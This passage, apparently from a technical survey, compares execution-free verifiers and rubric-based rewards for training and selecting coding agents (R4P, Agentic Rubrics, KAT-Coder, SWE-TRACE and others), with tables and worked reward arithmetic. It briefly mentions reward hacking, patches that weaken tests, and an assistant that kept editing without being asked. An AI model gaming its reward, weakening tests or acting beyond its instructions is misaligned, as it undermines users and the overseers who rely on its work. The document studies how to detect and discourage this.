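| One reading of the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Searching the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Searching, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

For Opus, access to the repository added one point and the template added six. This suggests that a verifier gains more from having to trace what the candidate does than from file access alone. Searching also had only a small benefit in *Dockerless*.

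In some of the remaining errors, the source code of an outside library was unavailable and the model guessed a function's behaviour from its name. Searching the project further would not help with these errors, but running the code would. Compilers also catch errors that readers miss. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of security fixes, language-model judges overlooked a plain syntax error. *Dockerless* reports that fine-tuning on trajectories from full environments scored 7.0 points higher on Rust and 13.3 higher on C, and the team suspects that compiler messages explain the difference. A grader that can also run checks avoids many of these problems, but it again needs a working environment.

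R4P can also misjudge a patch when the evidence is in the patch itself. In another Django task, a correct fix had to adapt an object before passing it to a new component. One wrong patch created the component before adapting the object. R4P accepted it with the incorrect explanation that the object was adapted first. Its reasoning repeated the patch's comments and reused, word for word, R4P's praise for the correct patches.

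### Where the tests are still needed

R4P and Dockerless both learned from patches that had already been tested. The test results determined R4P's training reward and which of GLM-5's examples Dockerless learned from. The verifier in *SWE-World*, which predicts a test report, also learned from records of real test runs, and it receives both the test code and the human fix when it scores a patch.

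Dockerless also needs a human-written fix for every task it scores, so it cannot choose among patches for a bug that nobody has fixed. R4P can, because it needs only the issue and the patches.

R4P may need fresh test results as well. Its weights stay fixed while the policy changes, and Xu and colleagues propose periodically checking it against real tests during longer training runs and updating it where the two disagree. That would require a supply of issues with tests throughout training. It would also leave a harder problem unsolved. These verifiers are most useful for projects without working tests, but both teams measured accuracy only on projects that have them.

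## Rubrics for judging a patch

R4P and Dockerless each give a patch a single verdict on its correctness. A rubric splits that verdict into criteria that a developer can read and fix.

### Why a list may be easier to grade

A judge that rates an answer from 1 to 10 has to decide what a good answer contains, how much each part matters, which parts this answer contains, and what number to give. Judges can differ on each of these decisions. A rubric fixes the first two in advance and breaks the rest into narrower questions, one per criterion. If the judge gets one of them wrong, the error affects only that criterion's share of the score.

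In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI turned this idea into a training method. For each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, a model read a reference answer and wrote seven or eight criteria on average, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the explicit version of the reward, the judge marks each criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share satisfied. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

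Compared with training on a plain 1–10 rating, the implicit version scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and 7% higher on hard multiple-choice science questions. It also did better overall than the explicit version. The experiment is therefore better evidence for telling the judge what to look for than for adding up separate marks.

A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows how much the reference answers contributed:

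| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two-thirds of the largest gain. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which avoid this problem.

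Rubrics helped weak judges most. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, adding the rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, almost as high as with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small judges with a rubric gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones, but that without the rubric, scores rose and differed between judges. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of biomedical research questions, replacing free-form ratings with a fixed checklist raised the rank correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82.

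*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* tested a judge on command-line tasks, which are closer to coding. The judge scored a successful attempt above a failed one 75.2% to 76.4% of the time using a single criterion and 78.3% of the time averaging three, a fairly small gain.

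### How Agentic Rubrics works

Criteria for a patch depend on the project, so whoever writes them needs to know the code. In Scale AI's method, which *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* introduced in January 2026, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository as it stood before the fix. It can read the code and existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the human fix or the project's history. It then writes criteria on four axes:

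- **File change:** the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch does not weaken tests, rename things on a large scale or change dependencies needlessly.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs, as far as a reader can tell.

Each criterion has a weight of 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). A judge, GPT-5, reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and marks each criterion 1 if the patch satisfies it and 0 if not. With w_i as the weight of criterion i and s_i as its mark,

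score = (w_1 × s_1 + … + w_n × s_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n)

As in R4P and Dockerless, the judge does not see the trajectory. Writing a rubric costs about 25 cents, and grading each patch against it costs about 0.3 cents. The expensive exploration happens only once per task, so the approach suits training methods that sample many attempts.

### What a weighted sum hides

Suppose a rubric for a crash fix has five criteria with weights 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Here, "hard requirement" means that failing any must-have criterion reduces the score to zero.

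| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the reported crash | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps existing callers working | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Handles empty input | 2 | yes | no | no |
| Changes only the relevant module | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Adds a test | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.7** | **0.7** | **0.6** |
| **With a hard requirement** | | **0** | **0.7** | **0.6** |

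Patch A does not fix the crash, yet it scores 0.7, the threshold the Scale team uses for accepting a patch when comparing rubrics with tests. It ties with B and beats C, both of which fix the crash. If these three patches formed a training group, A's advantage would be +0.03 and C's −0.07, so training would slightly reinforce a patch that fails at the main task.

Each must-have counts for less of the score in a longer rubric. Sonnet 4.5 writes more than 20 criteria per task on average. With 20 criteria of average weight 2, a patch could fail four must-haves and still score 0.7. But several criteria often depend on the same behaviour, so a patch that doesn't address the main problem in the issue usually fails more than one.

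A hard requirement changes A's advantage to −0.43 and C's to +0.17. The blocking criteria in FrontierCode work this way. But one mistake by the judge, or one unreasonable criterion, can now reject a good patch. As in Reflection's task reviews, small error rates add up. If each hard requirement wrongly fails 5% of correct patches, independently of the others, 90% of correct patches pass two requirements but only 66% pass eight.

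*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows, in experiments on text rather than code, that requiring an answer to pass every check in a rubric can reject correct work. When reports on cloud security had to pass every check in a model-written rubric, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed, largely because the checks required content that the task had not asked for. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, but it also passes a report whose one serious flaw is covered by a single check. In a set of answers that people had judged faithful to their sources, 41% passed when the judge applied ten checks separately, and 75% passed when it read the same checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict.

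Hard requirements therefore make the most sense for a few criteria that people have checked, or for passing the tests where reliable ones exist. The weights a model assigns are a weak basis for deciding which criteria a patch must meet. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the importance labels from the rubrics changed the score only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

A hard requirement also can't catch a defect that no criterion covers. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted Scale's method and applied it to 7,291 patches from 15 systems. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 even though it contained a malformed line that caused an error as soon as Python imported the file. A syntax check would have caught the error.

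### Results in best-of-16 selection

The Scale team sampled 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified from each of two Qwen models, and compared five ways of choosing among them:

| Method | How it chooses | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Self-consistency | the patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Patch classifier | GPT-5 judges the issue and patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
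| Agentic tests | Sonnet 4.5 writes tests and the patches run against them | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Agentic patch similarity | GPT-5 compares each patch with Sonnet 4.5's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| **Agentic rubrics** | GPT-5 grades each patch with Sonnet 4.5's rubric | **40.6%** | **54.2%** |
| Perfect choice | – | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics achieved 63% of the possible improvement over random choice for the first model and 56% for the second, compared with 50% and 41% for the patch classifier. Each result has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the rubrics' leads of 3.5 and 4.0 points over the classifier are not decisive on their own, but all the methods chose from the same patches, which reduces the noise in the comparison. The baselines don't include a specially trained verifier such as the one from *SWE-RM*, so it is unclear whether rubrics would beat one. A simple combination of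 rubrics and generated tests did better than either alone.

On the patches from Qwen3-32B, the rubric score had an AUC of 0.886. Patches that passed the tests mostly scored between 0.85 and 1, while the scores of failing patches varied widely and were often around 0.4 to 0.5. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when fewer of the top-scoring patches are false positives, was 0.722. Random scores would get about 0.23.

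This AUC, like those in *SWE-RM*, appears to pool patches from all tasks, which may inflate it. Gerek and colleagues instead calculated the AUC within each task and found an average of 0.826. The ranking was perfect on 27% of tasks and no better than chance on 9%. They had tuned the instructions for their rubric writer on some of the benchmark's tasks, but the average was slightly higher on the rest, at 0.838.

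Their results are less encouraging for strong agents. Passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest of the 15 systems, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.5. Failed patches from a good agent usually satisfy most of the criteria, so the score is a weak indicator of whether they work.

Faulty tests may have caused some of those failures. In one Django task, the issue described a crash on very large years, and 13 of the 15 systems fixed it by extending the existing error handling. Nine of these patches scored 1.0, but no system passed, because a test required a particular return value that was not in the issue.

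### The writer matters more than the judge

To measure the value of exploring the repository, the Scale team had Sonnet 4.5 write rubrics from the issue alone. The best-of-16 result fell by 4.0 points to 36.6% for Qwen3-32B, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. The Qwen3-32B result was slightly below the patch classifier's, so for that model rubrics beat a direct verdict only when their writer had read the code. For Qwen3-Coder, the rubrics kept most of their lead over the classifier.

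Exploration can make a criterion more specific. For a bug in SymPy's parser, the writer without access required only that the patch target the code for relational operators, while the writer with access required a new `visit_Compare` method in a named class. The second criterion is much easier to grade, but it would reject a correct patch that fixes the bug elsewhere.

The choice of model to write the rubrics had a larger effect. On patches from Qwen3-Coder, rubrics by Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all reached about 54%. Rubrics by two open-weight coding models reached about 45%, and those by Qwen3-32B about 43%, well below the 50.2% that GPT-5 achieved with no rubric. The team suggests that longer rubrics distinguish patches more finely, but Gemini 3 Pro's rubrics did as well as the Claude models' with far fewer criteria.

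The weaker rubric writers did worse partly because some of their rubrics were missing or unreadable. Qwen3-32B produced a valid file for only 74.6% of tasks, and every patch for the other tasks scored zero. If selection on those tasks was effectively random, the missing or unreadable rubrics explain roughly a third of its deficit.

Training can improve a model that writes weak rubrics. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Sonnet's rubric-writing trajectories. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy as a YES/NO patch classifier on 4,696 patches with test results. The rubric writer led to much better patch selection, and its training data needed no test results. But GPT-5 presumably still graded the patches against the fine-tuned writer's rubrics, while the classifier had to judge the patches itself.

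Changing the judge made little difference:

| Judge | Best of 16, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.6% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 54.2% |
| GPT-5, medium | 54.3% |
| GPT-5, high | 55.0% |

The judge was also consistent. When it graded 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, its marks varied on only 2% of them, compared with 9% for Qwen3-32B's criteria. Scores vary more when the rubric changes. Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, and a patch's score differed by about 0.11 between them on average, about four times the variation from repeating the judgment. Using one rubric for a whole training group applies the same overall strictness to every patch, but a different rubric could still rank the patches differently. Two rubrics for the same task ranked a set of four patches identically on only about a third of the tasks.

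### When the tests pass but the rubric score is low

A low score on a patch that passes the tests could reveal a problem they missed or come from a bad criterion. The Scale team examined such cases on 100 tasks, counting a score below 0.7 as a rejection. It classed 54% of these rejections as useful, compared with 78% of the rubric judgments in cases where the tests and the rubric agreed.

*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) lists missed root causes (17.5%) and missing edge cases (15.1%) among the main useful objections. The other objections included demands for one particular implementation and criteria that repeated an earlier objection. A repeated objection may be correct, but it lowers the score twice for the same problem.

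GPT-5 labelled each objection as useful or not, given the issue, the human fix and the tests. It had also marked the criteria as failed, so its labels may be biased toward confirming those verdicts. The paper reports no human check of the labels. The 54% is therefore a rough estimate, and it does not measure how often a maintainer would agree.

An example from Matplotlib shows how a rubric can catch a fault that tests miss. Saving a figure with a small inset plot caused a crash. The patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size whenever the code could not measure the inset, and the tests passed. The rubric also required the inset to keep its correct position and size. The patch did not ensure this, because the layout code would ignore a box of zero size. But the same rubric also required the patch to set a particular variable before a particular call, so a correct fix that worked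 another way would also have lost points.

Gerek and colleagues found a similar mixture in one Django patch that passed the tests but scored 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the human fix. One criterion correctly identified a regression in how Django grouped database results. Most of the gap came from other criteria, some of which required the human fix's method or received wrong marks from the judge.

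Scores for human fixes also show how demanding these rubrics are. The fixes averaged 0.82 with Scale's Sonnet-written rubrics and 0.81 in Gerek and colleagues' study, where 9.4% scored below 0.5. A merged fix can have shortcomings, so not all of these deductions are mistakes. But among agents' patches that passed, those written like the human fix averaged 0.872 and those written differently averaged 0.777. The criteria seem to favour the human approach, even though the model that wrote them was not shown it. The model may have inferred it from the code or memorised it in training.

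### From selection to training

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* reports no reinforcement learning, leaving it to future work and naming reward hacking and a changing policy as difficulties. Good selection results do not guarantee a good training reward, as *SWE-RM* found for learned verifiers.

In another of Gerek and colleagues' cases, four systems submitted patches that made the same effective change to a Django setting and nothing else. The judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. If these four formed a training group, the advantages would be +0.13 for the three and −0.39 for the fourth, so training would penalize the fourth patch even though it was not really different. Tests would have given all four the same reward, so there would have been no update.

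Broader rubrics for reinforcement learning have since included criteria for patches. The rubric in *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, has a criterion that the patch be minimal, address the root cause and stay within files the agent has read. The judge's marks for this criterion rose during training, but it has only 15% of the rubric's weight. The other 85% is for how well the agent checked its own work.

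## Rubrics for judging how the agent worked

Orchard's judge assesses how well an agent checked its own work, which requires reading the trajectory as well as the patch. Several other teams also grade trajectories, either to reward good working habits or to choose better training examples.

### What a final result cannot credit

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. An agent that reads the same file ten times, breaks a working function, repairs it and then passes the tests is therefore rewarded for all of those steps. If another agent reproduces the bug and finds the faulty function but gets one condition wrong in the fix, training discourages the diagnosis as strongly as the mistake.

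Some of this averages out over many attempts. Suppose half the attempts begin by reproducing the bug, and 60% of those pass, compared with 50% of the others. The average reward is 0.55, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.45 and each failure −0.55. Attempts that reproduce the bug have an average advantage of +0.05, so training will slowly reinforce the habit. But 40% of these attempts fail, and training on them discourages the habit, so the useful signal is small compared with the noise.

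A wasteful habit that doesn't affect the chance of passing has an average advantage of zero, so tests alone will not remove it, however long training lasts, unless the waste makes the agent run out of time or steps. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples, such as repeated tool calls and attempts to open files that do not exist. The agent recovers from these errors, so they rarely change the result.

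### Choosing each step with a judge

Huang, Yang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and ByteDance, use a judge to choose the agent's steps while it works:

1. The agent proposes three or five possible next actions.
2. The judge scores each action from 0 to 4 on four criteria and picks the one with the highest average.
3. The agent carries out only that action, and the process repeats.
4. At the end, the tests run. The team keeps the trajectory only if they pass.

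The team then fine-tunes the agent on 500 of these trajectories, so the judge selects training examples and does not supply a reward for reinforcement learning.

The four criteria each have a weight of 25%. One measures how well the action fits an ideal workflow of seven steps: run the existing tests, inspect the relevant files, write and run a script that reproduces the bug, edit the code, rerun the tests and the script, test edge cases, and summarise the changes. The other three cover how much useful information the action is likely to produce, whether it advances a sensible strategy, and whether it avoids errors and repetition.

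Suppose the agent has already found the faulty line. The judge might give an immediate edit 1 for workflow and 4 on the other three criteria, an average of 3.25. It might give a reproduction script 4 for workflow and 3, 3 and 4 on the others, an average of 3.5. The script scores higher overall, even though the edit is better on two of the four criteria.

In another version, the judge compares pairs of continuations, each five or seven steps long, and can see what happened when the agent ran them. In the first version, it judges each action before the agent runs it. Longer continuations also differ more, so a weak judge can recognise the differences more easily, but bad steps within a chosen continuation stay in the training data.

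The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified. The errors are avoidable ones, such as opening a missing file or trying to replace text that is not there.

| Training examples | Tasks solved | Attempts that ran tests | Attempts with such errors | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0% | 76.6% | – | – |
| Selected by tests only | 36.6% | 81.7% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
| Judge, 3 actions per step | 39.3% | 86.9% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
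| Judge, 5 actions per step | 42.6% | 87.8% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Judge, 3 continuations of 7 steps | 40.2% | 89.6% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Judge, 3 continuations of 5 steps | 40.5% | 87.1% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

All four versions with the judge beat selection by tests alone, the best by 6.0 points. The team reports no repeated training runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

A larger problem for interpreting the gain is that the judge has access to the correct patch. The patch shows which files and lines need to change, so the judge can steer the agent towards them even when nothing in the trajectory points there. Huang and colleagues credit part of the improved efficiency to this access. The resulting examples may include successes on tasks that the agent would rarely solve alone, which could help training whether or not the agent followed the ideal workflow. The team did not test a judge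 with only the patch or one with only the rubric, either of which would have helped to separate the effect of the patch from that of the rubric.

This also affects the team's most surprising result. A second experiment started from a stronger agent that had also been trained on 500 Claude Opus 4 trajectories. This agent solved 48.0% of tasks, while the judge, working as an agent, solved only 43%. Fine-tuning on examples selected by tests lowered the stronger agent's score to 46.8%, while fine-tuning on examples selected with the judge raised it to 50.6%. The team concludes that a judge must be good at verification but need not be better than the agent at solving tasks. That may be true, but a judge that is given the answer has a large advantage over the agent. The experiment does not show that a weaker model could guide a stronger one on a problem that neither had solved.

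### KAT-Coder's three tiers of rules

KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses judgments of the agent's conduct directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, the reward begins with three tiers of fixed rules:

| Tier | Attempts it applies to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Core task score | all | whether every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes |
| Behaviour constraints | all | repeated or garbled text, malformed or misplaced tool calls, redundant calls, too many calls at once, leftover temporary files |
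| Incentives for failed attempts | failures only | whether the agent found the relevant files, and how many tests pass |

The core score has the largest weight, though the report gives no figures. The third tier is the one that gives credit for useful work in a failed attempt. It measures the search for files with an F2 score, which combines precision (few irrelevant files) with recall (few missed ones) and gives recall more weight:

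F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Suppose two files are relevant. An agent that opens ten files, including both relevant ones, has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so its F2 score is 0.56. An agent that opens just one file, a relevant one, gets the same score, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The formula therefore allows a fairly broad search, but an agent that opened a hundred files to find both would score only 0.09.

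The team trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead of GRPO. PPO uses a second model, the value model, to predict the eventual reward at each point in the trajectory. A step's advantage tends to be positive if it raises the prediction and negative if it lowers it, so training can penalize a bad tool call without penalizing the whole attempt. During training, KAT-Coder's value model also receives information that the policy lacks, such as the final test results and later steps.

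KAT-Coder's developers also get fine-tuning examples from failed attempts. They give the agent hints about what to inspect or check, which raised the pass rate on tasks it had never solved to about 20%. They then keep the successful patch and have a model write a new trajectory that reaches it without the hints.

### Training a judge to find violations

Fixed rules cannot tell whether an agent tested its fix adequately or changed strategy for a good reason. For this, KAT-Coder uses a judge with a rubric. To write it, the team read real trajectories, collected recurring failures, and turned them into criteria with stated conditions. Typical failures include:

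- making no attempt to reproduce the bug
- not running existing tests that cover the reported failure
- trying the wrong test command or directory again and again
- squeezing a long Python program into a single command, where quotation marks and line breaks easily go wrong

The untrained judge did not apply the rubric consistently. The team therefore trained it by reinforcement learning on trajectories in which people had marked the violations and explained them. With V as the number of real violations, F as the number the judge finds, and I as the number it invents, its reward is

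reward = F / V − λ × I, if there are violations

reward = 1 − λ × I, if there are none

The constant λ sets the cost of a false accusation. The report does not give its value, so take 0.2 as an example:

| Real violations | Found | Invented | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

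A judge that flags everything scores worse than one that flags nothing, and silence earns full marks only if the trajectory is clean.

The choice of λ matters more than it appears to from the table. Suppose the judge suspects one violation in an otherwise clean trajectory and thinks it real with probability p. Flagging it adds 1 to the judge's reward if the judge is right and subtracts λ if it is wrong, so flagging raises the expected reward whenever p is above λ / (1 + λ). With λ at 0.2, that threshold is only 17%. If the judge is already sure of three other violations, a correct fourth adds just 0.25, and the threshold rises to 44%. A judge trained this way would therefore flag violations on the weakest evidence in the cleanest attempts. With λ at 1, it would need to be at least 50% sure in both cases.

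The report gives no accuracy figures for the trained judge. It says that the judge makes fewer mistakes caused by matching keywords, and that the reward system improves the pass rate and reduces token use, but it includes no run without the judge. KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2% among the five models compared. That score doesn't show how much the judge contributed, because the team had also changed the training tasks, repaired the sandbox, varied the agent's tools and merged several specialised models.

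### A separate rubric for each issue

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that KAT-Coder's report lacks. In this system, developed at the phone maker vivo, a model writes a new rubric for each issue. The rubric states which files or functions the agent should find, what kind of edit it should make, and how many steps are reasonable. It also calls for a coherent sequence of finding the fault, editing and checking.

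The paper's abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but in reinforcement learning the rubric produces a single score for the finished trajectory. A reward model assigns this score, s, between 0 and 1. It learned from pairs of trajectories for the same issue. In some pairs, only one trajectory had passed the tests. In others, a general-purpose model, MiniMax 2.5, had used the rubric to choose the better one. The policy's reward is then

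reward = (1 − γ) × s, if the tests fail

reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s, if the tests pass

where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, failures get between 0 and 0.3 and passes between 0.7 and 1. As with *SWE-RM*'s hybrid reward, no failure can outscore a pass.

In a group with both passes and failures, this usually means that good work in a failed attempt is discouraged less, not reinforced. The rubric has much more influence when every attempt fails. If four failures score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are comparable in size to the ±1 that the tests alone would produce in an evenly divided group. The same happens when four passing attempts get those scores.

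The team trained two sizes of Qwen model from the same starting points with and without the rubric score, and evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | 4B model: solved | 4B: tokens per issue | 30B model: solved | 30B: tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.8% | – | 59.2% | – |
| Tests only | 36.2% | 29,800 | 61.1% | 30,600 |
| Tests and rubric | 38.9% | 26,800 | 63.5% | 27,600 |

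The rubric added 2.7 and 2.4 points at the two model sizes and reduced token use by about 10%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of one agent can differ by this much, but the similar gains at both sizes make chance a less likely explanation. Training the smaller model on tests alone made it slightly worse, so most of the rubric's advantage there comes from avoiding that loss.

Better fine-tuning examples helped at least as much. Before reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues used a scoring program to choose each step in their examples. Like ByteDance's judge, the program had access to the answer, in this case the relevant tests and the location of the fix. Fine-tuning on these examples instead of ordinary successful trajectories raised the solve rate by 4.2 points for the small model and 2.8 for the large one.

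Step-by-step scoring is used again when the trained agent runs. The reward model scores several possible next actions, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. This raised the larger model's result from 63.5% to 71.2% and the average time per issue from 22 to 37 minutes. Running whole attempts in parallel and choosing among them reached 69.9% but took 64 minutes. The 71.2% is in some doubt because the rubric writer may have seen the benchmark's hidden tests. In the paper's notation, it receives the issue, the repository and the test suite, even at this stage. The authors say that it does not know the answer, but they do not specify whether the suite includes the hidden tests.

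### Learning from what developers kept

The rubrics so far reflect their writers' ideas of good work, which can be checked against records of what developers did with the code in real use. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, from the makers of the OpenHands coding agent and two universities, uses 38,241 conversations between developers and agents, split into 151,837 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent says it has finished.

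Only about 6% of segments have a label for whether the project merged the code. About 4% have a label for code survival:

survival = lines from the segment still present in the final merged change / lines the segment wrote

If an agent writes 200 lines and 150 of them remain, survival is 0.75. Survival assigns credit more precisely than a merge does, because a merged contribution may contain work from several segments, some of which a developer later replaced.

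To learn from the other segments, the team defined 24 features that a model can recognise in the conversation. Thirteen describe the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action or changing more than the user asked. Most of the rest describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 labelled the features without seeing whether the code had survived. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict both the features and the outcome. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3.

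The next table shows the critic's AUC for predicting survival and its success at choosing among eight attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The second column covers only the 148 benchmark tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed.

| Critic's training | AUC for survival | Tasks solved, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Benchmark trajectories only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
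| Real use, survival labels only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Real use, survival labels and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |

Learning the features seems to help, but less reliably than the table suggests. The 0.69 comes from the best of three ways to turn survival into a training label, and the other two gave 0.51 and 0.54. For predicting merges, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

The gain of 15.9 points in selection corresponds to about 4.7 points over the whole benchmark. Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet and four from Claude Opus. When the critic chose among four attempts by one model, it gained only 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus. Some of the gain from the mixed set may therefore come from recognising the stronger model's style of work.

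The team did not use the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, but used it to select segments for fine-tuning. A Qwen agent solved 46.6% of tasks before training, 47.8% after training on segments chosen by the critic, and 46.2% after training on random ones. The critic's selection beat the random one by eight tasks. Choosing segments whose code had actually survived completely, instead of relying on the critic's prediction of survival, worked much better and raised the score to 50.4%.

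### Learning from what users said

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen team, also used real conversations, but not to train a reward model. The team thought that users' intentions vary too much for a reward model to capture, and that a stronger policy would learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Instead, they trained the policy directly on how senior engineers at the company had responded to a coding assistant.

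The data consist of 125,528 trajectories with 535,737 labelled rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response. A Qwen model classified each reply by whether the user approved or disapproved of the assistant's previous work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request without comment.

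Among the negative messages, 56.6% concerned errors in carrying out the work, 21.1% misunderstandings, and 6.3% actions nobody had asked for. One engineer told the assistant to stop editing because they were still discussing the approach. Another asked why it had ignored a method written for exactly that purpose. A test of the final code could easily miss both problems.

The team compared three ways to train on the same conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning imitates every response. Reweighted fine-tuning imitates approved responses a little more strongly and rejected ones a little less. The third method, Span-KTO, makes rejected responses less likely. For each response, it compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model:

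r = sum over tokens of (log-probability in the trained model − log-probability in the starting model)

Training tries to increase σ(β × (r − z)) for approved responses and σ(β × (z − r)) for rejected ones, while the model simply imitates neutral responses. z is a running average of r, β is a small constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With β at 0.01 and z at 0, the value for a rejected response starts at 0.5. Once the model has lowered the log-probability of each of the response's 400 tokens by 0.25, r is −100 and the value is 0.73. Training has less effect on the response as the value approaches 1, so it does not keep suppressing the same response indefinitely.

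On SWE-bench Verified, Span-KTO reached 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Aone-bench, an internal set of software tasks, it raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. Reweighting gained only 1.0 point on SWE-bench Verified. Because all three methods used the same conversations, the difference comes from the labels and how training used them. The team reports the best checkpoint (saved version) for each method, which may inflate all the scores somewhat. But across the three SWE-bench variants, Span-KTO averaged at least 43.8% at every value of β tested, above ordinary fine-tuning's 41.8%.

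With reweighted fine-tuning, ignoring the rejected responses entirely lowered the average score across three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. A response that annoys a user may still contain many sensible steps, as can a failed attempt at a benchmark task.

The agent's conduct also improved, especially on tasks it failed to solve. On those tasks, a judge's score for efficiency rose by 34.5% and its score for communication by 26.5%, while no score rose by more than 6.8% on solved tasks. The judge scored six kinds of fault that correspond to the reasons for complaint in the training labels, so these results mainly confirm that the model learned what the labels contained.

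### Whether these rubrics enforce one way of working

An experienced programmer may find a bug by reading the code, fix it, and run one test. Another may make several failed attempts, each ruling out a possible cause. The first would lose marks under ByteDance's rubric for skipping steps, and the second might lose marks for errors. A rubric from *SWE-TRACE* that names the expected function could penalise an agent that correctly fixes the problem elsewhere, much as rubrics for patches tend to favour the human method.

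KAT-Coder's developers recognise the danger and give "unfair penalties for valid exploration" as one reason for using a judge instead of adding more fixed rules. Their rubric has a separate criterion for agents that correctly identify the cause without reproducing the bug, and it does not penalise an agent for failing to run relevant tests when none exist. Such conditions are probably the best protection a rubric can offer, but they cover only the exceptions its writers thought of.

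The results give the objection only limited support. In both the ByteDance and *SWE-TRACE* experiments, agents solved more tasks with fewer turns or tokens. If the rubrics had suppressed much useful exploration, the solve rate should have fallen. However, most of these tasks are bug fixes in projects with working tests, where the prescribed workflow fits well. An agent asked to reorganise code or investigate a vague complaint might need to work differently, and neither team tested that.

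It is also unclear how much the prescribed workflow contributed. ByteDance's judge had instructions to strongly favour reproduction scripts, but in the version with the largest gain, the share of attempts that ran one rose from 6.6% to 9.8%. Even if every additional script had turned a failure into a success, the increase would explain only about half of the 6.0-point gain. The team counted scripts by keyword search, so it may have missed some. The stronger agent already ran tests in about 96% of attempts, and the judge's selection did not increase that share. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports that several strong models often write their own tests. As agents improve, a criterion that requires tests will distinguish between fewer of them.

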